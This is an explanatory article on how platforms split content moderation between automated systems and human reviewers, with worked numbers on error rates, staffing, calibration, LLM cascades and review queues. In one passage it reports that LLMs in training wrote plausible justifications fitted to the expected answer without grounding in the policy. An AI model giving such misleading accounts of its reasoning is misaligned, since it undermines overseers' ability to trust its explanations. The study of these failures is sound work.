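# Dividing content moderation between AI and human reviewers: who decides, who checks, and when speed should come first

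## How do platforms combine software and people to moderate posts?

Content moderation means finding posts and accounts that break a platform's rules or the law, and deciding what to do about them. A platform can delete a post, cover it with a warning, show it to fewer people or suspend the account behind it. Large platforms use both software and reviewers, the people whom a platform or its contractor pays to judge posts against the rules. How a platform divides the work between them affects how quickly it removes harmful posts and how many harmless ones it also removes.

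Platforms use software to handle the volume of posts and to act quickly. Meta's *How technology detects violations*, from 2023, put the number of posts on Facebook and Instagram at billions a day, far more than the company's thousands of reviewers could read. IT-Online, a South African trade site, reported that TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first three months of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads, and that automated detection accounted for 178 million of them. Platforms also use people, to judge context and to be accountable for decisions, because the same words can be a threat or a joke between friends, and a user who loses an account wants somebody to answer for it.

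The mix of software and people has changed over time. Spam filters and lists of banned words came first, then tools for recognising copies of known files. In 2017 Google and Facebook announced that they were using machine learning to find extremist material that nobody had catalogued yet. When the pandemic abruptly reduced the number of reviewers at work in 2020, platforms filled the gap with automation. EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, asked them at the time to make this temporary. In July 2026 it accepted that automation was permanent and that the remaining question was under what conditions platforms should use it.

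### One post, from upload to appeal

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, contains one of the fuller public accounts of how a platform combines software and people. When someone uploads a video to TikTok, software scans it before any other user can see it.

Part of the scan is hash matching, which recognises copies of images and videos that somebody has already made a decision about. A program turns each file into a short string of characters and looks for that string in a list. For images of child sexual abuse, TikTok uses lists from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The method is fast because the software repeats the earlier decision without assessing the file again, but this also means that one mistaken entry in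 a list can take down every copy of a harmless picture.

Matching gets harder when the copy is inexact. Meta (2022) gave the example of an image carrying false health information, a screenshot of that image with a menu bar across the top, and a third version with two words changed to make the headline true. Software strict enough to leave the corrected version up may miss the screenshot, but loosening the match to catch the screenshot may also remove the correction.

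For material that matches nothing on a list, platforms usually use a classifier, a program that has learned from reviewers' past decisions and gives each post a score for how likely it is to break a rule. At Meta, the classifier only produced the score, and a separate enforcement system determined whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. This separation lets a platform give people more or less of the work by changing what happens at each score, without changing the classifier.

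On TikTok, a video goes live if the software's scan finds nothing. If the software finds a violation with high confidence, it removes the video automatically, which the company does only for violations it considers clear-cut, such as nudity. If the software finds a possible violation with less confidence, it passes the video to a human reviewer, which researchers call deferral. The reviewer then removes the video or releases it.

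Reviewers take cases by priority rather than in order of arrival. In November 2024, Meta said it ranked posts for review by how much harm they could do, how quickly people were sharing them and how likely they were to break a rule. Before it adopted this ranking, its reviewers spent most of their time on users' complaints, many of them about trivial or plainly harmless posts. Complaints can still lead to a review, and so can popularity. TikTok, for example, may review a video again once it has drawn many views.

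When TikTok removes a video, it tells the user why and offers an appeal to a reviewer, who can restore the video. The company restored 8.8 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online. That figure covers only removals that were reviewed again. Reviewers' decisions also become training data for the classifier, so they influence how it handles posts that no reviewer sees.

### Two kinds of error

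A wrong removal, or false positive, takes down or restricts a post that breaks no rule. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, describes an example from one of its early cases in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. To raise awareness of breast cancer, an Instagram user posted an image made up of photographs of its symptoms, some showing uncovered nipples. A nudity classifier removed the post, even though Meta's rules allowed nudity for medical purposes and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image.

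A missed violation, or false negative, is a post that breaks a rule but stays up. In another Oversight Board case, a Polish user posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. Meta's automated systems did not classify the post as a call for transgender people to kill themselves.

Two measures keep track of these errors. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break a rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above or below which the system acts without asking a person. Suppose that 10,000 posts arrive, that 100 of them break a rule, and that a classifier scores them all from 0 to 1. With invented but realistic numbers, two thresholds might work out like this:

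| Flag posts scoring above | Posts flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Violations missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 62 | 95% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 50% | 80% |

If every flagged post is removed, the lower threshold takes down 80 harmless posts. A platform can avoid some of the trade-off between wrong removals and missed violations by using both thresholds. The software removes the 40 posts that score above 0.9, and reviewers check the 120 that score between 0.5 and 0.9. If the reviewers judge correctly, they find 42 more violations and clear 78 harmless posts, which leaves 2 wrong removals and 20 missed violations. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes platforms using hate-speech classifiers this way.

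Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is not very informative here, because a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on the 10,000 posts above. Platforms' published figures show the same problem. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the numbers that eight platforms published for the second half of 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 for users' videos but a recall of 0.0015. The companies produced these figures themselves, and recall is especially hard to verify from outside because somebody first has to find the violations that the software missed. The sound way to estimate those is an audit sample, in which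 people carefully judge randomly chosen decisions, including decisions to leave posts alone.

### Who decides, and who looks afterwards

The possible divisions of labour run from all human to all automatic.

1. People decide alone. A user complains about a post, and a reviewer reads it and rules. Bluesky (2026), a social network with 41 million users, handles complaints about posts like this.
2. Software flags and people decide. This is review before action: nothing happens to the post until a reviewer has ruled. YouTube describes it as its practice in the majority of cases, with automatic decisions only where the software's confidence is high.
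3. Software acts and people check every action. Bluesky put an automatic "needs-review" label on 370,000 accounts in 2025, mostly to contain spam attacks. The label is a temporary hold that gives reviewers time to decide what to do with the account.
4. Software acts, and people see only appeals and samples. At TikTok, software dealt with 93.8% of violating content in the EU in the second half of 2025 without human review, as the trade site Global Dating Insights reported, but a user who objects can still get a reviewer.
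5. Software decides alone, and nobody looks later. Meta lets software close some users' complaints by itself. Most posts that score low on every check also end up here, since they go up and no person ever examines them.

The third and fourth arrangements are both forms of review after action, but checking every action takes far more labour than checking only those that users appeal. However, relying on appeals leaves any mistake uncorrected if the user does not contest it.

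Even when a person must review a post before the platform acts on it, software that scans posts before publication temporarily restricts the ones it holds for review. For example, nobody can watch a TikTok video while it waits for a reviewer.

Software can also check human reviewers' decisions. A reviewer rules on a post, a program judges it independently, and if they disagree, the case goes to someone more senior. There is little public evidence that platforms do this. The closest is a January 2025 statement by Meta, quoted by Kayyali, that it had begun using AI for "a second opinion on some content" before enforcing its rules. Meta did not say whether the first opinion came from a person or from other software.

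Few platforms pick one arrangement and apply it throughout. Bluesky published the share of each warning label that its staff applied by hand in 2025, and the split follows the type of content closely:

| Label | Times applied in 2025 | Applied by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10.79 million | 1% |
| Suggestive | 3.42 million | 3% |
| Nudity | 389,000 | 18% |
| Self-harm | 21,000 | 8% |
| Rude | 295,000 | 100% |
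| Intolerant | 60,000 | 100% |
| Threat | 16,000 | 100% |

Platforms use software to sort pictures, where the question is mostly what the image contains, and have people handle speech because judging it depends on who is talking to whom. Severity also affects who reviews a post. On Bluesky, human reviewers took part in 98.9% of removals for child safety, although hash matching catches known images.

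Reported automation varies even more between platforms. In the EU's public database of moderation decisions, Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok reported most of its decisions as fully automated, while X reported almost none. X's entries are hard to believe because it marked nearly all its decisions as manual yet acted on posts almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their own reports but recorded no decisions in the database as fully automated. Given these inconsistencies, someone needs to check what platforms report about who makes their decisions.

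### From classifiers to models that read the rules

For years the division of work between software and people seemed fairly stable. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) reported that software had long taken the lead on spam and would begin to do so on more types of content, but that people were still critical for judging content such as bullying. Classifiers of that period learned patterns from thousands of labelled examples, not from the rule itself, so when a platform rewrote a rule, people had to label new examples and engineers had to retrain the classifier.

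A large language model (LLM) is a general-purpose AI model that can check whether a post breaks a written policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta do this. They give the model a single text containing an instruction, the policy and the post, often with details such as the account's name and recent posts. The model reasons through the policy in steps, then gives an answer and a probability that the post is a violation. The system acts if the probability reaches a threshold, which engineers set using test cases to meet a target for precision or recall.

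Training an LLM on the particular task still helps, but it can take far fewer examples. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and earns a reward for good ones, often did as well with a few hundred examples as conventional training of an LLM did with tens of thousands. A newly trained team of expert reviewers produces only a few hundred labels a week, so this saves a lot of labeling time. Some models use a written policy instead of examples. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann and Turk, 2026) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a developer's policy and returns a decision with an explanation.

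*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, September 2026) compared AI models with the moderation system that Bluesky runs. Two researchers independently judged 1,000 randomly chosen posts, and a third settled disagreements. About 27 posts broke a rule. Bluesky's system made no wrong flags but caught only 12% of the violations. The best LLM, given the full policy, caught 67%, but 45% of its flags were wrong. The sample contained so few violations that the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large. Which system is better depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. The LLM is far better at finding cases for human reviewers, but a platform that removed every post the LLM flagged would take down almost as many harmless posts as harmful ones.

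Adding detailed rules to the prompt roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and brought their judgments closer to the researchers'. But Neumann and Turk warn that a policy in a prompt does not fully control what a model does, and the Bluesky test gives some support for this. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two of the models to cite the rules behind their decisions, each cited only about half of the 177 rules, though some of the others may not have applied. Llama Guard, a model built for safety filtering, did worse than the general model it was based on, even when given the whole policy.

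A model's explanations can also be unreliable. Liu and colleagues saw models in training write plausible justifications to fit the expected answer, with no real grounding in the policy. They also found that the probabilities bunched near 0 and 1, because a model has usually stated its conclusion by the time it gives a score. Few cases therefore look doubtful, which makes it hard for a platform to choose which ones to send to people. To address this, they ran the model several times on the same post and averaged the results.

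Cost still limits where a platform can use the strongest models. Running one of them over the 4,000 posts in the full Bluesky test cost $26 to $49, or about a cent a post, which would come to roughly $10 million per billion posts. It therefore still makes sense to screen posts with hash matching and small classifiers first, then have an LLM review the ones they flag.

The standard reason for sending a post to a human reviewer was that software could not read context, but LLMs can read a good deal of it. Human reviewers, meanwhile, have to apply long policies. Majumdar and colleagues counted 26,298 words in Meta's. TikTok told California that it was starting to use LLMs and that they could make moderation more precise and consistent than human reviewers do. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was already doing half of all content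 review at Meta by June 2026.

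## Could people check every automated decision?

On a large platform, people could probably check most of what the software removes, but not everything it leaves up. A made-up example with round numbers shows why.

Suppose that users upload 10 million posts a day and that 1% of these, or 100,000, break a rule. A classifier with a recall of 90% flags 90,000 of them. It also flags 0.5% of the 9.9 million harmless posts, which adds 49,500 wrong flags. Precision is therefore about 65%: harmless posts are so numerous that even a very low error rate makes more than a third of the flags wrong. If each reviewer makes 400 judgements a day, the workload looks like this:

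| What people check | Judgements a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision, including posts left up | 10,000,000 | 25,000 |
| Every flagged post | 139,500 | about 350 |
| Appeals, if the platform removes every flagged post and users contest 10% of removals | 13,950 | about 35 |

Leaving a post up is also a decision, and the software makes it 9.86 million times a day. About one in a thousand of those posts, or 10,000 a day, is a violation that the classifier missed. A reviewer reading these posts would find a violation about once every two and a half days, while a reviewer checking flagged posts would find about 140 wrong flags a day. So a rule requiring a person to check every automated decision could mean hiring 350 people or 25,000, depending on whether it covers the posts that stay up.

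If people checked only appeals, about 35,500 wrong removals a day would stand, even if every appeal came from someone whose post was harmless.

The figure of 350 also depends on the classifier's threshold. If the platform lowered the threshold until the classifier flagged 2% of harmless posts, checking the flags would take more than 700 reviewers, not counting those needed for any extra violations it caught.

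### Volumes and staff on real platforms

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the output of Facebook and Instagram at hundreds of billions of pieces of content in three months. Even at 200 billion, the lowest number that phrase allows, people would have to judge 2.2 billion items a day. If each reviewer judged 400 a day, that would take about 5.5 million reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for 2023, when there were already 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. To cover everything, each reviewer would have had to read more than four posts a second for eight hours a day.

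Meta removed less than 1% of the content in that quarter of 2025. On the same assumptions, checking every removal would take about 55,000 reviewers if the share was close to 1%, or about 5,500 if it was closer to 0.1%.

The reports that platforms filed in the EU for the second half of 2025 contain actual counts. Trujillo and colleagues collected the number of times each platform acted on its own initiative against something that broke its terms. Dividing those totals by 184 days and 400 judgements gives a rough idea of the staff it would take to check every action:

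| Platform | Actions in the EU, July to December 2025 | Reviewers needed to check each one |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 3,500 |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 2,500 |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 2,300 |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 760 |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 30.0 million | 410 |
| X | 20.9 million | 280 |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 270 |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 50 |

Somebody has to fill these positions seven days a week, so the number of employees would be higher. The counts are also uncertain. YouTube reported 30 million actions but entered only about 170,000 of them in the EU's database. It also reported 6,024 reviewers who work in no particular language, without explaining what they do. If these reviewers are available for EU cases, YouTube could check every action several times.

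TikTok has less spare review capacity. The trade site Social Media Today (2026) reported that the company had 3,738 reviewers for the EU in the first half of 2026, and checking every action at the rate in the table would occupy nearly all of them. Checking only the videos and other uploads that software removes would take fewer people. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in that half-year, 94.1% of them without human review, or about 540,000 automated removals a day. About 1,350 reviewers could check each of those once. That is roughly half the number of reviewer positions TikTok has cut since October 2024, when it had 6,354 reviewers for the region.

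Most of the decisions those 1,350 people checked would be correct. TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 proved correct, according to Social Media Today. At that rate, a reviewer checking 400 removals a day would find about ten wrong ones, and the whole team would find about 13,000. Reviewers would find more mistakes at Meta. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means more than 30 mistakes in 400 removals. Meta estimates precision from samples of the content it has acted on, and the figures cover human reviewers' decisions as well as the software's.

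Much of what software removes is spam, and leaving that out shrinks the task a great deal. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counted 23.8 million posts removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, excluding ads and Marketplace listings. Software removed 19.3 million of them, and more than half of those were spam. (The Facebook total in the table above is much larger partly because most of Meta's entries in the EU database concern accounts.) In three categories where wording and context matter a lot, the division was very different:

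| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed by software |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,356,000 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% |

Software made about 728,000 removals in these three categories, or 4,000 a day. Ten reviewers could check them all if each could read every language. The EU has 24 official languages, so Meta would need more than ten reviewers, but still very few for a company of its size. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave automated removals of this kind unchecked.

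Checking removals would still miss other automated decisions that affect users. Facebook also reduced the reach of about 10 million posts in the EU over the same six months, and software made about 8 million of those decisions. Checking those 8 million decisions too would increase the work by about 40%.

Daily averages also hide how unevenly the work arrives. Lykouris and Weng point out that the number of posts and the number of reviewers on duty both fluctuate, so a fixed threshold sends people too many cases at some hours and too few at others. Software faults can make this worse. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of wrong removals for a short time in late 2025. A review team sized for an ordinary day would fall behind during such a period.

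The other difficulty is language, because a reviewer who reads only German can't help clear a backlog in French. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had 634 reviewers for French in October 2024, and that the number for German had fallen from 837 to 597 in a year. Over the same year, the number of reviewers who worked in no particular language, checking things such as profiles and photos, rose from 413 to 1,508.

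### How many people would it take to find what software misses?

Nobody can read every post that stays up, but software can rank posts so that people read the most suspicious ones first. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well this would work on Twitter, now X. The team started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from one day in September 2022, a month before Elon Musk bought the company, and drew a sample of 540,000 original tweets in eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. Three native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct, which bans attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion or gender, so other insults did not count.

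On average across the languages, about 0.29% of tweets were hateful. That amounted to some 225,000 tweets a day, of which about 11,000 called for or threatened violence.

Five months later, the researchers looked up the same tweets. Only 20.4% of the hateful ones were gone, including some that users may have deleted themselves. Account suspensions, which were certainly Twitter's doing, explain 8.6%. Of the other tweets, 56% of scams and 50% of adult content had disappeared. After adjusting for differences in authors and tweets, the researchers found that a hateful tweet was no more likely to disappear than a neutral one. They found no sign that Twitter gave priority to violent hate or to the tweets with the most engagement. The data cover Twitter under its old management and the first months of the new one, and X may work differently today.

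Tonneau and colleagues then tested whether software could do the job alone. Of several widely used classifiers, Perspective API, a commercial tool, performed best in all eight languages. The last column below gives its average precision, which summarizes precision across all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranking tweets at random would score below 0.01.

| Language | Hateful tweets | Gone after five months | Average precision of best classifier |
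|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 20% | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 18% | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 9% | 0.21 |
| German | 0.25% | 16% | 0.12 |
| English | 0.19% | 26% | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 22% | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 24% | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 23% | 0.02 |

The removal rates are based on 32 to 181 hateful tweets per language, too few to show that Twitter treated the languages differently. It is much clearer that the classifiers were weak, because no threshold in any language combined high precision with high recall. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful caused the most wrong flags, and the classifiers also misclassified tweets that quoted hate speech to object to it.

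GPT-5.1, an LLM that OpenAI released in late 2025, also reached high recall only with very low precision. That result probably understates what LLMs can do. The researchers gave the model a short definition of hate speech instead of Twitter's policy, and their definition counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, which may have led it to flag more posts. In the Bluesky test by Majumdar and colleagues, the best LLM had the full policy and was more precise, but that test covered all of Bluesky's rules, so the results are not directly comparable. OpenAI has also released stronger models since.

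The classifiers were bad at deciding which tweets were hateful, but their scores were useful for sorting tweets for review. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A person reading that group would find one hateful tweet in about 22, compared with one in about 345 when reading tweets at random.

### The cost of reading from the top

Tonneau and colleagues used this ranking to simulate a system in which people review tweets before any action is taken. The system multiplies the classifier's score for each tweet by a measure of the likes, replies and shares the tweet drew in its first ten minutes. Reviewers work down the list from the highest result until they run out of time. The simulation measures how much engagement with hateful tweets this would prevent, using engagement as a stand-in for the number of people who see the tweets.

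With the staff that X reported in 2023, reviewers would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate across the six languages for which the company gave numbers. The reduction would have been substantial in English, French and German but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Roughly 1,000 reviewers could prevent most engagement with hate in German. Arabic would need at least ten times as many, because there are far more Arabic tweets and the classifier ranks them less accurately.

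Across all eight languages, the number of reviewers depends heavily on the goal and on how many people judge each tweet:

| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | Positions needed | Cost as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
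| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |

Preventing engagement with hateful tweets takes less work than finding every one, because most of them reach hardly anyone. Two-thirds drew no reaction in their first ten minutes, and the top 11% accounted for 80% of the engagement. A platform that lets reviewers ignore the rest won't catch every hateful tweet, but it still spares users most of the exposure.

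The researchers compared these costs with the largest fines regulators can impose. With three reviewers per tweet, an 80% reduction for all English tweets worldwide would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, while Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10%. For German it would cost about $21 million, while the German law in force at the time, the Network Enforcement Act, set a maximum fine of €50 million. French and German together would cost 0.8% of revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 6% under the EU's Digital Services Act. Covering all eight languages would cost an estimated 7.9%, which exceeds the EU maximum and, because the estimate is uncertain, might also exceed the British one.

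These comparisons show that a company of Twitter's size could afford the work, but not that the fines make it worthwhile, because a company will weigh the fine it expects to pay rather than the legal maximum. Germany's law had little visible effect, since hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in languages without such a law.

Several assumptions raise or lower the cost estimates. Three people judge each tweet, which triples the cost compared with the single reviewer many platforms use. Each reviewer checks 100 tweets an hour, twice the pace in the invented example, which may be reasonable for short texts but not for video. Wages are $20 an hour for English and are adjusted for local prices in other languages, down to $4.53 for Arabic. The total excludes managers, training and software. The staffing comparison assumes that 31% of X's reviewers work on hate speech,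 a share taken from a later report on its manual decisions.

The simulation also assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see as a violation, though the study's own trained annotators agreed with one another only moderately. It further assumes that reviewers act soon after a tweet appears. But the system can rank a tweet only after ten minutes of engagement, and the simulation measures the harm prevented over those same ten minutes. The estimated benefit therefore holds only if later readers concentrate on the same tweets as early readers.

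Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists on platforms because of how companies allocate their resources, not because of technical limits. The evidence supports this conclusion for English and German. Their cost figures imply that reaching the 80% goal would take about 1,100 positions for English and 470 for German, which large platforms could fill. The conclusion is less convincing for Arabic and Turkish, which account for most of the 21,665 positions, largely because the classifier ranks tweets in those languages so poorly that people have to read much further down the list. Better software would save the most labour in these two languages. The study did not try an LLM for the ranking, since GPT-5.1 gave only a yes or no for each tweet.

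## Which decisions should go to a person?

A platform that cannot check everything has to choose which decisions its reviewers see. A review is worthwhile when the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs its cost. For a single post, that depends on how likely the post is to break a rule, how bad each kind of mistake would be, and how much a reviewer's time is worth.

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes human oversight from systems that divide cases between software and people. Under human oversight, a person sees the software's decision and accepts or overrules it. When cases are divided, either the software or a person decides each one alone, so the system needs a rule for choosing who decides.

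### The two-threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a post breaks a rule, M the cost of a missed violation, W the cost of a wrong removal and r the cost of a review. If the software leaves the post up, the expected cost is pM. If it removes the post, the expected cost is (1 − p)W. Software working alone should choose the cheaper option. A reviewer who never makes mistakes eliminates both risks at a price of r, so the platform should ask one whenever

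min(pM, (1 − p)W) > r

This condition holds when p is between r/M and 1 − r/W. The platform should act without asking a reviewer outside that range, leaving the post up when p is lower, because a violation is so unlikely, and removing it when p is higher, because a violation is so likely.

Suppose that a missed violation has a loss of 4, a wrong removal a loss of 2 and a review a loss of 0.2. Review then has the lowest expected loss when the probability p that a post breaks the rules is between 0.05 and 0.90. It is most valuable at p = 1/3, where leaving the post up and removing it both have an expected loss of about 1.33.

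Real reviewers do make mistakes. If a reviewer misjudges 10% of violations and 10% of harmless posts, the expected cost of asking is 0.2 plus a tenth of pM + (1 − p)W, which works out at 0.4 + 0.2p. Review is then worthwhile only between about 0.11 and 0.73:

| Probability of a violation | Cost of leaving up | Cost of removing | Cost of a perfect review | Cost of a review with 10% errors | Best choice |
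|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.96 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Leave up |
| 0.08 | 0.32 | 1.84 | 0.20 | 0.42 | Review only if the reviewer is perfect, otherwise leave up |
| 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.48 | Review |
| 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.56 | Review only if the reviewer is perfect, otherwise remove |
| 0.95 | 3.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.59 | Remove |

The upper threshold falls so far because a reviewer who looks at likely violations will release some of them by mistake. At p = 0.80, the expected loss from the reviewer's errors is 0.36, nearly as much as the 0.40 from removing the post without a review. With these losses, a reviewer who is wrong more than about 43% of the time is not worth asking about any post. The software's uncertainty is therefore not enough to justify a review. For example, a review adds little when a doubtful post is in a dialect that no reviewer understands.

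The thresholds should also differ between types of decision. If the harm from missing a credible threat is 40 instead of 4, a perfect reviewer is worth asking at any probability above 0.005. If W is 20 because a mistaken account suspension would make someone lose their business, the software should not suspend the account by itself unless p exceeds 0.99.

These costs are judgements, and they depend on whose losses the platform counts. A wrong removal usually harms the person who posted much more than it harms the company. If the company counted only its own loss and set W at 0.2, no post would be worth reviewing, and the software would remove every post with a probability above about 0.05.

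### Scores that match real frequencies

The rule depends on p, but a platform only has a classifier's score, which can be far from p. Scores are calibrated when they match how often posts with that score break the platform's rules. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition: 80% of the cases that a model scores at 0.8 should be positive.

Suppose a classifier gives 10,000 posts a score of 0.95, but only 70% of them are violations. Since 0.95 is above the upper threshold, the platform removes all of them automatically, and 3,000 of the removals are wrong. Because the true probability of a violation was 0.70, all of the posts were worth sending to a reviewer, even one who errs 10% of the time.

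A classifier's scores can also be calibrated overall but not for particular groups. Suppose it gives a score of 0.90 to equal numbers of posts in two languages, and 98% of these posts are violations in one language but only 82% in the other. The average is 90%, which matches the score, but removing all these posts would cause nine times as many wrong removals in the second language.

Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, developed a method for finding and correcting such gaps. Engineers list the features that matter, such as a user's age and country, and the method trains decision trees to find combinations of features and scores where the model is too confident or not confident enough. It corrects the scores and repeats the process until they stop improving on data kept aside for testing. On more than 120 of Meta's models, the method reduced calibration error in 86% of cases, though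 that figure isn't specific to moderation.

Calibration is a problem for LLMs too. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models that screen users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' answers. Several were 90% to 100% confident in most of their judgements. The researchers grouped judgements by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share that were correct. Even for the best models, the average gap was 14.4 percentage points on users' messages and 11.4 on chatbots' answers. One model was very good at spotting harmful messages written to get past filters, but its gap on them was 34.9 points.

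Those models are now old, but Meta's researchers had a related problem in 2025, when their LLM's probabilities bunched near 0 and 1. A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. A model that is right 95% of the time is still hard to use for routing if it is equally confident when it is wrong.

### Marking out where to trust the software

If the scores are unreliable, people can decide in advance which kinds of post to leave to the model. Lai, Carton and colleagues tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) with 240 crowdworkers, who each had to choose at least ten keywords. For three-quarters of them, the system reported a comment only if it contained one of their keywords and a model also classified it as toxic. The rest wrote plain keyword filters, like those volunteer Reddit moderators use, which reported every comment containing a keyword.

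Half of each group worked with Wikipedia comments, the kind of text the model had been trained on. For these comments, combining keywords with the model gave higher precision than using either alone. For example, the word "you" is useless as a filter by itself, but the model was good at telling whether a comment used it in a personal attack.

The other half worked with Reddit comments, which were unfamiliar to the model. By itself, the model made about two wrong flags for every three correct ones, even with a threshold of 0.93. Adding keywords improved its precision, but not beyond what plain keyword filters achieved. Rules written by people can limit the damage from a weak model, but can't turn it into a good one. When the researchers tried a version of the model without such rules in a real Reddit community, the moderators asked them to turn it off because of the wrong flags.

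Keywords only crudely describe where a model is reliable, and an LLM with a written policy needs them less. But platforms can apply the same idea to whole categories of content. Bluesky does something similar. It automates most labels for adult images, but its staff apply every label for threats.

### Passing hard cases to stronger models

Platforms can also use a cascade to reduce the number of doubtful posts. Cheap software screens every post, an LLM judges the ones it flags, and people get only the cases that are still unclear.

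*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the two automated stages of a cascade that TikTok had put into service by July 2025. The first compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and filters out any that are not similar enough, which removed 97.5% of traffic. An LLM that can process images then judges the remaining 2.5%.

In a live trial covering 12 kinds of violation, the cascade increased the number of automatic actions by 41% and improved precision by 19%. It used 1.5% of the computing power needed to run the LLM on every video. The savings for text could be similar. The strongest models cost about a cent per post in the Bluesky test, so checking 2.5% of a billion posts would cost about $250,000, compared with about $10 million for checking all of them.

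The weakness of a cascade is that later stages can't catch violations the first one drops. If the first model passes on 90% of violations and the LLM catches 80% of those, the cascade catches 72% of all violations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. It is probably greatest for new kinds of violation, because they don't resemble anything in the bank.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a research review, describes a final stage in which an LLM decides easy cases by itself and human experts decide those that involve contested values, cultural context or unclear intent. For the experts' cases, the LLM points out the relevant parts of the policy and drafts reasons. In the earlier example of a platform with 10 million posts a day, the classifier flagged 139,500. If an LLM settled four-fifths of those, people would have 27,900 left to judge. The platform would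 still need to know that the LLM was passing the right cases to people, which again depends on calibration.

### When the queue fills up

The two-threshold rule treats the burden of a review as fixed, but on a busy day each post sent to a reviewer also delays the posts behind it.

Suppose that 1,000 posts an hour fall between the thresholds and reviewers can judge 800, taking the oldest first. After ten hours, 2,000 posts are waiting and a new arrival will wait two and a half hours. If most people who see a post do so within its first two hours, the reviewers' decisions will come too late to affect most of those views. The platform would do better to let the software decide 200 of the less important cases each hour, so that reviewers could judge the other 800 promptly. A platform that lowers its thresholds in a crisis can make the backlog worse by sending reviewers more cases when they are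 already behind.

Lykouris and Weng developed a mathematical model of how software chooses which posts to send to human reviewers. Posts arrive over time, and each belongs to a type, such as videos with certain words in the caption. The software can identify a post's type but not how harmful the individual post is. It provisionally keeps or removes the post and decides whether to queue it for review. The provisional decision stands until a reviewer reaches the post. Each post also has a lifetime, after which people stop looking at it.

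According to the model, fixed thresholds fail to account for how much posts of the same type differ and for the queue of posts waiting for review.

Two invented types of post illustrate the first fault. In type A, half the posts do 0.1 units of harm in each period they stay up, and the other half do 0.1 units of good. In type B, 30% do 1 unit of harm and 70% do 1 unit of good. A fixed threshold would send type A to reviewers first because it is on the borderline. But reviewing a type A post prevents only 0.05 units of loss per period on average, while reviewing a type B post prevents 0.3. Reviewers' time is therefore better spent on type B, even though the software is more likely to be right about those posts on its own.

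Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that deals with both faults. It estimates the total loss that reviewing a post could prevent, which is the average loss per period multiplied by the post's lifetime. The post joins the queue only if this loss, scaled down, is at least as large as the number of posts of the same type already waiting. A free reviewer takes the oldest post from the type with the longest queue, with an adjustment for how quickly people can review that type.

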